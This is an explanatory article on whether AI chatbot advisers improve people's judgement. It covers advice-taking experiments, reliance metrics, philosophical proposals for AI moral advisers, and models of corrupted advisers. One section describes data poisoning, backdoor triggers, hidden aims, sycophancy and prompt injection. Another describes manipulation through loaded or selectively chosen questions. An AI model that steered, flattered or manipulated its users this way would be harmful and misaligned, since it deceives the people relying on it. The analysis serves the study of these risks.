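# Whether AI advisers improve people's judgement, and how corrupted inputs or manipulation can defeat them

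## How advice and its effect on judgement are measured

An AI adviser is an AI system, usually a chatbot, that a person consults before making a judgement or decision. Most of these chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue the text it is given. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that people ask chatbots about jobs, friendships and relationships. Researchers have begun to study whether the answers improve people's moral and practical judgement. They also study advisers that have been compromised, either because someone planted false material in the text they learn from or read, or because the company behind them steers them towards a goal the user doesn't know about.

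Suppose an office worker notices that a colleague has claimed expenses for journeys he never made. She asks a chatbot whether to report him. The chatbot recommends speaking to him privately first and gives two reasons. She decides to do that. Whether the advice improved her judgement depends on what "improved" means, and it can mean at least four things.

### Four meanings of improvement

The advice may make her answer more accurate. Her problem is partly factual, since it depends on whether the firm's rules require her to report, whether the law protects her if she does, and how often such reports lead to action. A researcher who knows these facts can score her answers before and after the advice.

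Advice may help a person make choices that better fit her own values, but testing this requires a measure of those values that does not depend on the choice itself. Park and colleagues gave 121 people a 21-item values questionnaire and used the scores to work out which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas. They then varied the advisers' decisions and reasons separately. For example, someone who puts family first might read that she should turn down a promotion to be with her children, or that she should take it because the money is how she will care for them. When participants chose which adviser they would ask, 40% of their choices went to the one that argued from their own values for the option those values did not favour, 31% to the one that matched both their values and the favoured option, and 29% to the one that matched only the favoured option. The study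 measured which adviser people preferred and did not compare their decisions before and after advice. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that one value can motivate different actions, so the "favoured" option is an inference from the questionnaire.

Her reasoning may improve regardless of what she chooses. She might consider the colleague's side, or realise that she has seen only two receipts. The obvious test is to have judges score people's written reasons without knowing who received advice. How useful this test is depends on the scoring sheet.

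Advice from a chatbot may also help a person reason better later, on a different subject and without the chatbot. To measure this, researchers have to take the adviser away and set a new problem. A person's answers can become more accurate without their reasoning improving in this way, because someone who copies a correct answer may learn nothing from it.

Usually only the last three meanings can be tested on moral questions, because a test of accuracy needs an answer key, and people who disagree about the question will disagree about the key. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, used two dilemmas chosen because they have no objectively correct answer. In one, pulling a switch diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five; in the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge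 to his death. The 130 participants rated on a six-point scale whether the sacrifice was appropriate, read a counterargument by ChatGPT against their answer, and rated the sacrifice again. About 32% reversed their judgement on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. ChatGPT argued against whichever side a person had taken, so these figures combine changes from yes to no with changes from no to yes. Changes in opposite directions can't both be gains in accuracy, so the figures don't measure whether judgements became more accurate.

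### The judge-advisor experiment

Tamura and colleagues used a version of the standard design in this field, the judge-advisor system, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A person, the judge, gives a first answer, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer that may differ from the first. For numerical answers, researchers summarise the change as the weight of advice:

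weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it entirely. In *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) write the same relation as a weighted average, in which the final answer is the advice times its weight plus the first answer times 1 minus that weight.

Suppose the office worker estimates how many out of 100 reports like hers lead to an investigation. Her first answer is 40, the chatbot's figure is 60, and she settles on 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 points between them, so the weight is 0.5. If the correct number is 55, her error has fallen from 15 to 5. Now suppose someone has corrupted the chatbot and its figure is 20. With the same weight, she ends at 30, and her error grows from 15 to 25. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so a study that records only the weight measures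 how much the advice influenced her but not whether it improved her estimate.

If errors below the truth are negative and errors above it are positive, the final error is (1 − *w*) times the first error plus *w* times the adviser's error, where *w* is the weight given to the advice. The worker's first error was −15 and the honest adviser's was +5, so the two partly cancelled. The corrupted adviser's error was −35, on the same side as hers, so nothing cancelled. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would have increased the size of her final error from 5 to 9 with the honest advice and reduced it from 25 to 21 with the corrupted advice.

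People tend to give advice less weight than their own estimates in such tasks. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) reports that an early review put the usual weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and that a recent meta-analysis put the average at 0.39. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Assuming the adviser is honest, they mostly regard it as a mistake, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either.

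An average weight can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model each judge as declining the advice, adopting it outright or compromising. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving three-tenths of the way towards the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it while the other seven ignore it. If the advice is false, the second pattern leaves some people completely misled and most unaffected. A few judges move away from the advice or overshoot it, which puts their weight outside the range from 0 to 1. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* puts such cases at perhaps under 5%. Researchers often set the negative values to zero, which raises the average slightly.

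When the correct answers are known, the effect of advice can be measured by how much it changes accuracy. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies from 2006 to 2020, nearly all of them about human advisers. One piece of advice reduced the error of numerical estimates by about 20%, but poor enough advice made estimates less accurate because participants rarely ignored it altogether. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which estimates moved by almost 50% for advice that people considered perfect, about 30% for average advice and still about 10% for bad advice. Confidence does not reliably show whether advice helped, since Kämmer and colleagues found that it generally rises after advice, including in studies where accuracy did not.

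The calculation depends on the first answer, which also lets researchers compare the final answers with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone, and with the best possible combination of the two, a benchmark that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) recommends. But asking for a first answer changes how people use the advice. Kämmer and colleagues report that people who had not first made their own estimate ended up closer to the adviser's. Most people don't write down an answer before asking a chatbot, so laboratory weights may well understate how far chatbots move them. Most of these experiments also give people advice they didn't ask for, which they may resist more.

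The formula fails for yes-or-no questions such as "Should I report him?" If the advice matches the first answer, the denominator is zero, and if it differs, the weight can only be 0 or 1. Researchers have several ways around this. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the advice only when it contradicted their first choice, after a trial with ten students in which matching advice changed nobody's decision. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a design that asks for a yes-or-no prediction and a confidence rating before and after the advice, which records changes in confidence even when the prediction stays the same. The six-point scale of Tamura and colleagues serves the same purpose.

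### Deference and appropriate reliance

Two people can have a weight of 1 for different reasons. One reads the chatbot's case for speaking to the colleague first, checks it against what she knows, and agrees. The other shows deference, which means adopting the adviser's verdict because the adviser gave it, whether or not its reasons are convincing. The formula doesn't distinguish the two, but an experimenter can try to by giving some people the verdict with its reasons and others only the verdict.

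Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested the effect of advice on 1,269 people's judgements of the footbridge dilemma. They randomly assigned people to advice for or against pushing the man and compared the groups, without recording anyone's judgement before the advice. Among those who knew that the adviser was ChatGPT, 70% judged pushing right after reasoned advice in favour, and 27% after reasoned advice against. Without the reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, and the differences between reasoned and bare advice were not statistically significant. Results were similar when the advice was attributed to a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues conclude that any advice offers an easy way out of a painful dilemma. That looks like deference, but the footbridge dilemma is a weak test of it because people can easily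 think of the main arguments themselves, namely that pushing saves five lives at the loss of one and that it is wrong to use a man to stop a trolley.

Deferring to a good adviser works well as long as the adviser stays good. A better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found three main scoring methods. Ten studies used the oldest method, which records whether the advice and the person's final answer were each right. Ten used a newer method, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which counts only cases where the person's first answer and the advice disagree. The other two measured whether the AI's influence on the person helped or harmed the final decision. The table compares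 the two common methods.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Older scoring | Newer scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
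| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted |

The top row shows why the newer scoring exists. The older scoring gives credit to a person who was right all along and happened to agree with a correct adviser, though she has shown no skill in telling good advice from bad. Some studies used cruder measures with the same problem. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched, but neither figure measures whether agreeing or switching was wise. Someone who accepts everything from an adviser that is right 90 times in 100 gets 90% of her final answers correct but rejects none of the ten errors. If somebody corrupts the adviser, her accuracy falls exactly as far as the adviser's does.

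Researchers need to know the correct answers to score appropriate reliance as the table defines it, so on moral questions they can score it only in part. For instance, they can check whether people reject advice that misstates the facts or gives reasons that do not support its verdict.

### Where an adviser can be corrupted

The answer on the office worker's screen has several sources, and different people can reach each of them.

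Developers first train the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. The model predicts the next fragment of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the right fragment more probable. What the collection contains about loyalty, whistle-blowing and expense fraud will affect later answers on those subjects. Dataset suppliers, employees and anyone who can publish a page that the developer's software collects can add to the collection. Adding false or malicious material is called data poisoning. A poisoner can use it to train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. The trigger might be the name of one firm, and a tester who never types that name would see nothing odd.

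In the next stage, training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. Park and colleagues point out that these preferences may not capture the values behind them. If raters like to hear that they are right, the result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or justify the user beyond what the facts support. This can happen without any tampering. The people who run this stage can also deliberately give the model a hidden aim, which is a goal that the user is not told about. Krügel and colleagues warn that chatbots give developers considerable power over users' moral judgements. Raters have a smaller share of this power, as does anyone who can slip examples into the comparison data or who retrains and redistributes a model whose parameters are public.

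The operator, the business that offers the chatbot to users, then writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. If the worker's employer supplies the chatbot, one sentence in the system prompt could make it steer every complaint towards the personnel department and away from outside regulators. Adding that sentence takes a few minutes and no retraining, and an intruder with access to the operator's settings could do it too.

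Many chatbots also retrieve text while they answer, such as web pages, documents or notes stored from earlier conversations. Whoever writes that text can influence the answer. The text may be false, or it may contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction that the model follows as if its user or operator had given it. Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and other text in one stream, with no reliable barrier between them. In the worker's case, the writer might be the colleague himself, if she pastes in his emails and asks what to make of them.

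Finally, the wording of a user's own question can change the advice. In the December 2022 conversations that Krügel and colleagues used, ChatGPT received the trolley dilemma in different wordings and advised sometimes for sacrificing one person to save others and sometimes against it. By the time they wrote up their results, ChatGPT reliably recognised the dilemma and no longer took a side, but that is little evidence of how it handles less famous dilemmas. A user who describes a colleague as "a thief" and one who describes him as "a friend in debt" may get different advice without either meaning to influence it. Someone who writes a question for others to copy can influence the advice deliberately.

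Users may struggle to tell a poisoned answer, a steered answer and an ordinary mistake apart, because all three can have exactly the same wording.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument is relevant to which of the four improvements matters most and whether people should defer to even a reliable adviser on moral questions, but it can't be used to estimate how often advisers fail. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as the best weight to give an adviser with a known rate of corruption. They don't establish whether real advisers meet those assumptions.

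Experiments on people can show that advice caused a change if participants are randomly assigned to receive it, but they don't closely resemble ordinary life. Kämmer and colleagues observe that laboratory decisions typically take minutes and that participants have little at stake beyond a small bonus. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people, often on unfamiliar tasks, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

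Tests on models allow researchers to corrupt an adviser in a known way and record its output thousands of times, but they don't measure anyone's judgement. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI evaluation in general for concentrating on the model and neglecting the interaction between model and user. Records of everyday use come closest to capturing that interaction, since they contain real questions from people with something at stake, but they seldom include a comparison group or the person's answer before receiving advice. A report of a real failure proves that the failure can happen, but doesn't establish how often it does.

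Researchers often test detection methods with an audit, a systematic examination of a model for behaviour or aims that its users would not expect. They plant a backdoor or a hidden aim in the model and count how often the auditors find it. The result applies only to the kinds of corruption the researchers thought to plant.

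## Philosophical arguments for and against AI moral advisers

Philosophers proposed AI moral advisers years before chatbots became common, and they disagreed mainly about how much of the judging the machine should do. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) distinguished exhaustive enhancement, in which the system works out what is right and people do as it directs, from auxiliary enhancement, in which the system assists and the person decides. Later writers took up this distinction.

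### Three designs for an adviser

The exhaustive proposals come from machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. Lara and Deckers describe an extreme one from 2001 by Dietrich, who thought humans were so badly equipped for morality that they should bring about their own extinction and leave the Earth to ethical robots. Gips had made a milder suggestion in 1995 that machines should guide human decisions because they are tireless, impartial and consistent. Lara and Deckers imagine that such a system could be put in charge either through a brain implant that directs people's actions or through a political system that punishes anyone who deviates from the machine's rulings.

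An exhaustive system needs a moral theory, and people disagree about which one is right. Lara and Deckers cite an MIT survey of over two million people in more than 200 countries, in which judgements about what a driverless car should do in a moral dilemma varied significantly between cultures. They add that fixing today's values in a machine would rule out the kind of moral change that turned people against slavery.

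They also claim that computers cannot make moral judgements, because they lack emotional sensitivity and can only apply parameters fixed in advance. This claim is less convincing now that language models respond in detail to situations nobody programmed them for. An adviser also may not need to be a moral agent. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that the validity of moral reasoning does not depend on who or what produced it.

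The best-known auxiliary proposal comes from Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start with a person who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up, so she often falls short of her own standard. Their adviser would gather the facts and recommend whatever best fits the principles she has given it. They model it on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which judges from no particular person's point of view, the adviser would tell her what she ought to do if she holds those principles. A user without worked-out principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the adviser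 would derive her principles from the answers. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts had set up.

Lara and Deckers think this leaves the user too passive. Once she has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the system's answer, and she doesn't need to follow how the system reached it. They propose a Socratic assistant with no list of approved values. The user gives a first answer, the system questions it, and the user makes the final decision. The assistant would check her factual claims, point out vague concepts and fallacies, explain the main ethical theories, and warn her if she is short of sleep.

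An exhaustive adviser might order the office worker to report her colleague. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser might tell her that she should speak to him first, since she ranks fairness above loyalty but believes people deserve a chance to explain. A Socratic adviser would ask what she has seen besides the two receipts.

### Right action without understanding

Several philosophers object to taking moral verdicts from anyone, human or machine. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply their arguments to AI. The main one, which they take from Hills, can be set out like this:

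1. A person who understands why an act is wrong can work out what to do in new cases and can justify herself to others.
2. A person who accepts a verdict on someone's authority gains the verdict without the understanding.
3. So a person who defers to a moral adviser may act rightly this time without becoming any better at judging.

Suppose the office worker follows the chatbot's advice and speaks to her colleague privately. A year later she finds that her manager is falsifying his expenses. If the chatbot advised a private talk because the colleague might have made an honest mistake and couldn't harm her, that reason may not apply to a manager who can dismiss her. She would notice the difference if she had understood the reason.

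The argument shows that deference fails to improve the judge, but not that she should have refused the advice. If the adviser is more reliable than she is, the colleague may be better off when she defers, and his interests count too. Fileva, whom Landes and colleagues also discuss, rejects moral deference in many cases but not all. She argues that people have a duty to help their community work out what is right, and that someone who merely follows authorities is free-riding on those who do the work. Her objection is stronger if an adviser can be corrupted, because in a society where everyone defers, nobody is left to notice that the advice has gone wrong.

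An adviser can also give reasons with its verdict, in which case the second premise no longer holds automatically. Landes and colleagues contrast two ways of learning that it is raining. A friend can tell you, or he can point at the window so that you see for yourself. They want advisers to do the moral equivalent of pointing. This works only if the reasons are good and people consider them. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, bare verdicts moved people about as much as reasoned ones, which suggests that many people don't consider the reasons.

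### A test of language models as moral assistants

Galatolo and colleagues tried to measure whether language models can supply good reasons. They place the proposed advisers on a spectrum from exhaustive to auxiliary and favour the auxiliary end, because they think an adviser improves people only by exposing them to sound reasoning. Their benchmark, AMAeval, splits that reasoning into two steps. The first is to derive a precept for the situation from an abstract value. For example, when a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants help to die, the value of sanctity leads to the precept that he should uphold the sanctity of life. They call this step abductive because it involves looking for a rule that would honour the value if followed. The second step, which is deductive, is to check whether an action and its consequences satisfy the precept.

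OpenAI's GPT-4o and its smaller version wrote the scenarios, actions, precepts and arguments. For the second step, they wrote arguments both that the action satisfied the precept and that it didn't, which produced plausible but wrong arguments. Judges from a pool of eight people with at least graduate-level education then rated the arguments. They scored the first step from 1 to 4, or marked the value as irrelevant, and marked the second step as correct or incorrect. Galatolo and colleagues had 18 openly available models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families rate the existing arguments, which allowed a direct comparison with the human ratings. The models also wrote their own arguments, which a separate trained classifier scored.

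The best model at rating the first step agreed with the human judges 42% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the five labels at random. On the second step, the best figure was 71%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The best scores for writing were much higher, at 80% for the first step and 98% for the second, both by Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. But the classifier that assigned these scores agreed with human ratings on only 75% of test examples for each step, so the 98% means that an unreliable classifier accepted nearly everything the model wrote. The overall score gives half its weight to the writing scores and subtracts a penalty for rating errors. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters came first with 62 points, and by the published formula about 42 of its points, before the penalty, came from the classifier.

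The best-supported finding is that models did worse at deriving a precept from a value than at applying one, since this holds in the comparison with human ratings. This matters because most real disagreement about the office worker's problem would be over what loyalty or fairness requires of her. Galatolo and colleagues left out commercial models and models trained to reason at length before answering, so their results can't be used to judge the chatbots most people consult. No one in the study received advice, either. An important difference from the Socratic design is that "the relevant moral authorities" of a society, not the user, would supply the values.

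### An adviser faithful to bad values

Giubilini and Savulescu raise the objection that their proposed adviser would work equally well for a saint or a psychopath.

1. The adviser recommends whatever best serves the values the user has entered.
2. Some users have bad values.
3. A person with bad values does more harm when she pursues them efficiently.
4. So the adviser makes some users act worse.

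They reply that a group of moral experts should build in "moral filters", for example against advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that killing or stealing is occasionally right, as when someone steals to save a starving person, but consider such cases too rare to matter much for everyday advice. Galatolo and colleagues answer that choosing where to draw the line is itself a moral stance, which brings back the disagreement that was a problem for the exhaustive proposals. This is true but a minor objection, because people who disagree about moral theory can agree on a short list of prohibitions. A bigger weakness is that a short list catches only gross wrongs. A filter against killing and stealing would miss a user's contempt for a colleague because of where he comes from, and the adviser could then help the user find a respectable way to act on it.

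Giubilini and Savulescu also hope that surprising advice will lead people to revise their principles. They describe a user who wants to help others as effectively as possible and is advised to give away half her income. She might decide that she has a duty to give more than she thought, or settle for giving a third, or conclude that her moral theory asks too much. Any of these would bring her principles and judgements closer together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But a user can reach equilibrium by lowering her standards until the advice stops bothering her. Giubilini and Savulescu admit a related difficulty, that the user judges the adviser's answers by the same criteria that produced them.

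A further problem affects even users with decent values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* criticises proposals of this kind for overlooking that people's values often change and that people may not recognise all of them. An adviser that still applies the answers a user gave three years ago may be relying on values the user no longer fully holds.

The objection also partly applies to the Socratic assistant. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the idea as SocrAI and considered the complaint that it would merely train people to argue for anything. He replied that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if people had to make them consistent, conceptually precise and factually well founded. That may be true, but a consistent and well-informed egoist would meet those requirements. Lara and Deckers hold that logic can't settle whether to follow an egoist's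 conclusions, so they include a check for "ethical plausibility", in which the assistant tells the user when she departs from common sense or the law. If this check brings in substantive moral content, as Volkman and Gabriels (2023) suggest in *AI Moral Enhancement*, someone has to choose that content.

### Moral skill without practice

The objection about skill, which Landes and colleagues take largely from Vallor, goes beyond the claim that deference fails to teach.

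1. Judging well is a skill, which includes noticing what matters in a situation, and people keep it through practice.
2. An adviser that deliberates for its users takes away the practice.
3. So regular users become worse at judging than they were before they had the adviser.

If the conclusion is right, an adviser does the most harm when it fails, because by then its users have lost the ability to manage without it or catch its mistakes. Landes and colleagues compare such advisers to satellite navigation, which research has linked to a loss of people's ability to find their way. They think losing moral skill is worse, because map-reading is useful only for getting somewhere, while moral skill is valuable in itself.

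None of these philosophers measured anyone's moral skill, and the evidence about navigation is only an analogy. The truth of the second premise also depends on the adviser's design. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would mostly take over fact-finding about bins and eggs that its users weren't doing anyway. A machine can also teach by example. Landes and colleagues cite research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after watching how AI plays. But Go has rules that determine who has won, whereas the office worker may never learn whether a private word was the right choice.

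Lara and Deckers designed their assistant to give users practice in moral reasoning, and they judge a design partly by how well its users would decide if the machine stopped working. The difficulty is getting people to use it. Landes and colleagues concede that people can find it infuriating to have their inconsistencies pointed out, and Lara accepts that only those who already value an examined life will be willing to take part. These people probably need the assistant least, and everyone else can ask an ordinary chatbot for an answer instead.

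### Power over many consciences

Lara and Deckers worry that the designers of an exhaustive system would promote their own ends. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, extend the worry to commercial advisers, which a company could program to nudge users towards choices that suit the company or its business partners. A general version of the argument runs as follows:

1. What an adviser recommends depends on settings that its builder, or an intruder, can change.
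2. Many people consult the same adviser and follow it without checking.
3. So one change can move the judgements of all these people in the same direction at once.
4. No one should have that power without the users' knowledge.

Churches and newspapers have long had some of this power, but a chatbot gives its advice in private. A whole congregation hears the same sermon, and anyone can object to it. The office worker has no way of knowing that 10,000 other employees got the same advice, which mentioned the personnel department but not the regulator.

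Erler and Müller suggest several protections, including critical judgement by users, reviews, a certification process and a detailed justification for every recommendation. Reviews work well for products that visibly fail, but bad moral advice often has no visible effect that a user could report. A certificate covers the adviser only as it was when examined, and an operator can rewrite the system prompt afterwards. A justification can be true and still mislead by omission, as when an adviser correctly says that the personnel department knows the firm's procedures but leaves out other relevant facts. Giubilini and Savulescu's panel of experts would move the power to the panel without reducing it. Consulting advisers from competing companies should help more, if they don't all run on the same underlying model.

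Exhaustive systems are the most exposed to corruption, because the values, the reasoning and the verdict all come from the machine. With the brain implant, a corrupted ruling would lead to action without any human decision. In Giubilini and Savulescu's design, the user supplies the values, so she might notice if an attacker changed them. But the attacker could instead falsify the facts, for instance by listing a factory farm as free range, and the user consults the adviser because she can't check such things. Landes and colleagues add that people tend to think their own values are superior and may therefore trust whatever an adviser claims to derive from them, which would make a corrupted recommendation harder to doubt.

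A Socratic adviser appears safest, since it gives no verdict that could be corrupted. Landes and colleagues note that people can learn from a prompt even if its source is insincere or ignorant. In their example, a biologist hears a colleague's running joke that she has messed up her statistics, thinks back over her draft and finds a real error. She doesn't have to trust the colleague, because she has checked the error herself.

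### Manipulation and steering by questions

Whether a questioner can still manipulate people depends partly on what manipulation is. Lara reports an account on which manipulating someone means bypassing her capacity for reason, either by exploiting non-rational parts of her psychology or by influencing her in a way that isn't transparent to her. He discusses manipulation in connection with nudges, which are changes to the way choices are presented that make one option more likely without forbidding the others. Some nudges make people stop and think, but critics call the ones that exploit mental shortcuts manipulative. An AI assistant that learned from a user's past behaviour could keep tailoring the way it presents choices to her, which Lara, following Yeung, calls "hypernudging".

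Some accounts count influence as manipulation only if its target is unaware of it. The philosopher Michael Klenk objects to this requirement. For example, the chatbot could announce that it will try to make the office worker feel guilty, then remind her every hour what dismissal would do to her colleague's children. She knows what it is doing, but the reminders may still wear her down without giving her any new reason. If manipulation had to be covert, a company could also avoid the charge by disclosing its methods in the terms of service. Lara's formula avoids this problem because exploiting non-rational psychology is enough by itself. But the other half of the formula, lack of transparency, seems too broad. Hardly anyone can follow how a language model arrives at its output, so if any lack of transparency counts, even an honest adviser manipulates its users. A narrower test would be whether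 the influence depends on keeping something from the user that would change how she weighs the advice.

By that test, a Socratic adviser can manipulate. The crudest method is the loaded question. Landes and colleagues give the example "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which implies a verdict while appearing to ask for one. Manipulation through the choice of subject is harder to detect. A chatbot could ask the office worker five fair questions about her colleague's family and his debts, and none about the other employees who would take the blame if the money were missed. She would reason for herself, but only about facts that someone else had selected. Unlike the biologist, who could check her statistics without trusting the joker, the office worker can't check questions that the chatbot never asked.

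The adviser could also apply its standards unevenly, demanding evidence when she leans towards reporting and accepting a hunch when she leans against it. The standards themselves may also favour one moral view. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to challenge a user who justifies one action by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons regardless of consequences. The assistant would ask for a single higher criterion that reconciles the two justifications, but a philosopher who believes in several independent duties would deny that they need reconciling.

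Lara proposes that the assistant have no human or animal form and not imitate the user's emotions, and that the user be able to pause at any time and ask where its information comes from. These safeguards limit emotional pressure and false facts, but they don't address a biased selection of questions. The design could even make the bias last longer. Lara counts it as an advantage that people will find their conclusions more motivating because they reached them through their own effort, but this would apply equally to a conclusion that someone had steered them towards. The office worker could check for uneven treatment by starting a second conversation with the opposite first answer and comparing how hard the adviser presses her, but she would first need some reason to suspect it.

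## Mathematical models of a user whose adviser may be biased or corrupted

A user who suspects that her adviser is steering her must still decide how much weight to give its advice. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate the best weight, and how far a biased adviser can sway a user who reasons perfectly, but the results depend on assumptions about how the adviser fails and what the user knows.

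### How rare corruption changes the best weight

The following model is an illustration, not a published result. The office worker again estimates how many out of 100 reports like hers lead to an investigation. Over many such questions, her own errors average zero and their squares average *H*. The chatbot's ordinary errors also average zero, and their squares average *A*. With probability *p*, corruption shifts the chatbot's figure by a further *b* points. Her errors, the chatbot's ordinary errors and the corruption are independent, and she always gives the advice the same weight, *w*.

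Her final error is again the weighted average of her own error and the chatbot's. Squaring it and averaging over many questions removes the product of the two errors, because they are independent and hers average out to zero. The chatbot's average squared error is *A*, plus *b*² in a fraction *p* of cases. This gives:

expected squared error = (1 − w)² H + w² (A + p b²)

More weight on the advice shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

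best weight = H / (H + A + p b²)

Suppose *H* is 100, *A* is 25 and *b* is 40. Her estimate is then typically off by about 10 points and the chatbot's by about 5, while a corrupted answer is about 40 points too high. Without advice, her expected squared error is 100. The table compares a weight of 0.8, which is best if the chatbot is never corrupted, with 0.39, the average weight in the meta-analysis of advice experiments.

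| Rate of corruption | Error at weight 0.8 | Error at weight 0.39 | Best weight | Error at best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 41.0 | 0.80 | 20 |
| 5% | 71.2 | 53.2 | 0.49 | 51.2 |
| 10% | 122.4 | 65.3 | 0.35 | 64.9 |

If the user gives the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.8, it stops helping once about 7.8% of answers are corrupted. Discounting the advice doubles her error if the chatbot is honest, but is close to the best she can do if 5% of answers are corrupted. So whether egocentric discounting is a mistake depends on the corruption rate, which users rarely know. If she knew the rate, she would never need to ignore the chatbot completely, because in this model advice helps on average whenever its weight is below twice the best weight.

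The averages combine very different results. At a weight of 0.8, her expected squared error is 20 after an honest answer and 1,044 after a corrupted one. If 5% of answers are corrupted, they account for nearly three-quarters of the total expected squared error. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. If her errors followed a bell curve and she cared about their absolute size rather than their square, the advice would help until about 15.5% of answers were corrupted.

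She could also look at the advice before choosing a weight, which the model doesn't allow. Honest advice would typically differ from her own estimate by about 11 points, so a gap of 40 should make her suspicious. An attacker who wanted to avoid notice would choose a smaller shift. If every answer were 10 points too high, her expected squared error at a weight of 0.8 would be 84, so she would still do better with the advice than without it.

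A small shift can do more damage when many people share it. Suppose 100 workers make independent estimates, each with an expected squared error of 100. Their errors largely cancel, so the average of their estimates has an expected squared error of only 1. If they all give the same honest answer from the chatbot a weight of 0.8, each worker's error falls to 20, but the error of the group's average rises to 16 because they all share the chatbot's error. With the constant shift of 10 points, the group's error rises to 80. A firm that surveyed its staff to learn how well its reporting system worked would therefore get a much more accurate average if they hadn't asked the chatbot.

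The model also assumes that corruption is equally likely on every question, but a backdoor could target only the most important ones. If errors on the corrupted questions do ten times as much harm as errors on the rest, the break-even rate at a weight of 0.8 falls from 7.8% to about 0.8%. The user can't estimate the actual corruption rate from the chatbot's record on ordinary questions. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser of uncertain motives who gains trust by being reliable, and describes when such an adviser benefits from exploiting that trust.

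### An adviser with a known bias

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed an adviser who knows more than the user and wants something slightly different. Suppose a saver asks what share of her savings to invest. The best share for her, *t*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows *t*. Her loss is the squared distance between *t* and the share she invests. The adviser earns commission and would prefer her to invest *t* + *b*, where *b* now stands for the bias. His loss is the squared distance between *t* + *b* and the share she invests, so what he says affects his loss only through her choice. She knows *b* but can't check what he says.

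Let the bias be 0.1. If she believed exact figures, he would add 0.1 to each of them. She would expect this and subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and exact figures would soon mean nothing. A vaguer message can still be credible, because he doesn't want her to invest too much either. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", depending on whether *t* is below or above a cut at *x*. After "low" she invests the average of the lower range, *x*/2, and after "high" the average of the upper range, (1 + *x*)/2. If *t* is exactly at the cut, he must be indifferent between the two messages, so the share he prefers must lie halfway between her two responses:

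x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and she invests either 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows that *t* is 0.3 wants her to invest 0.4, which is halfway between those two amounts. He prefers to say "low" when *t* is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so he has no reason to lie.

With more messages, the same condition at every cut makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length *d*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. Since *d* has to be positive, *N* distinct messages can survive only if:

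2N(N − 1)b < 1

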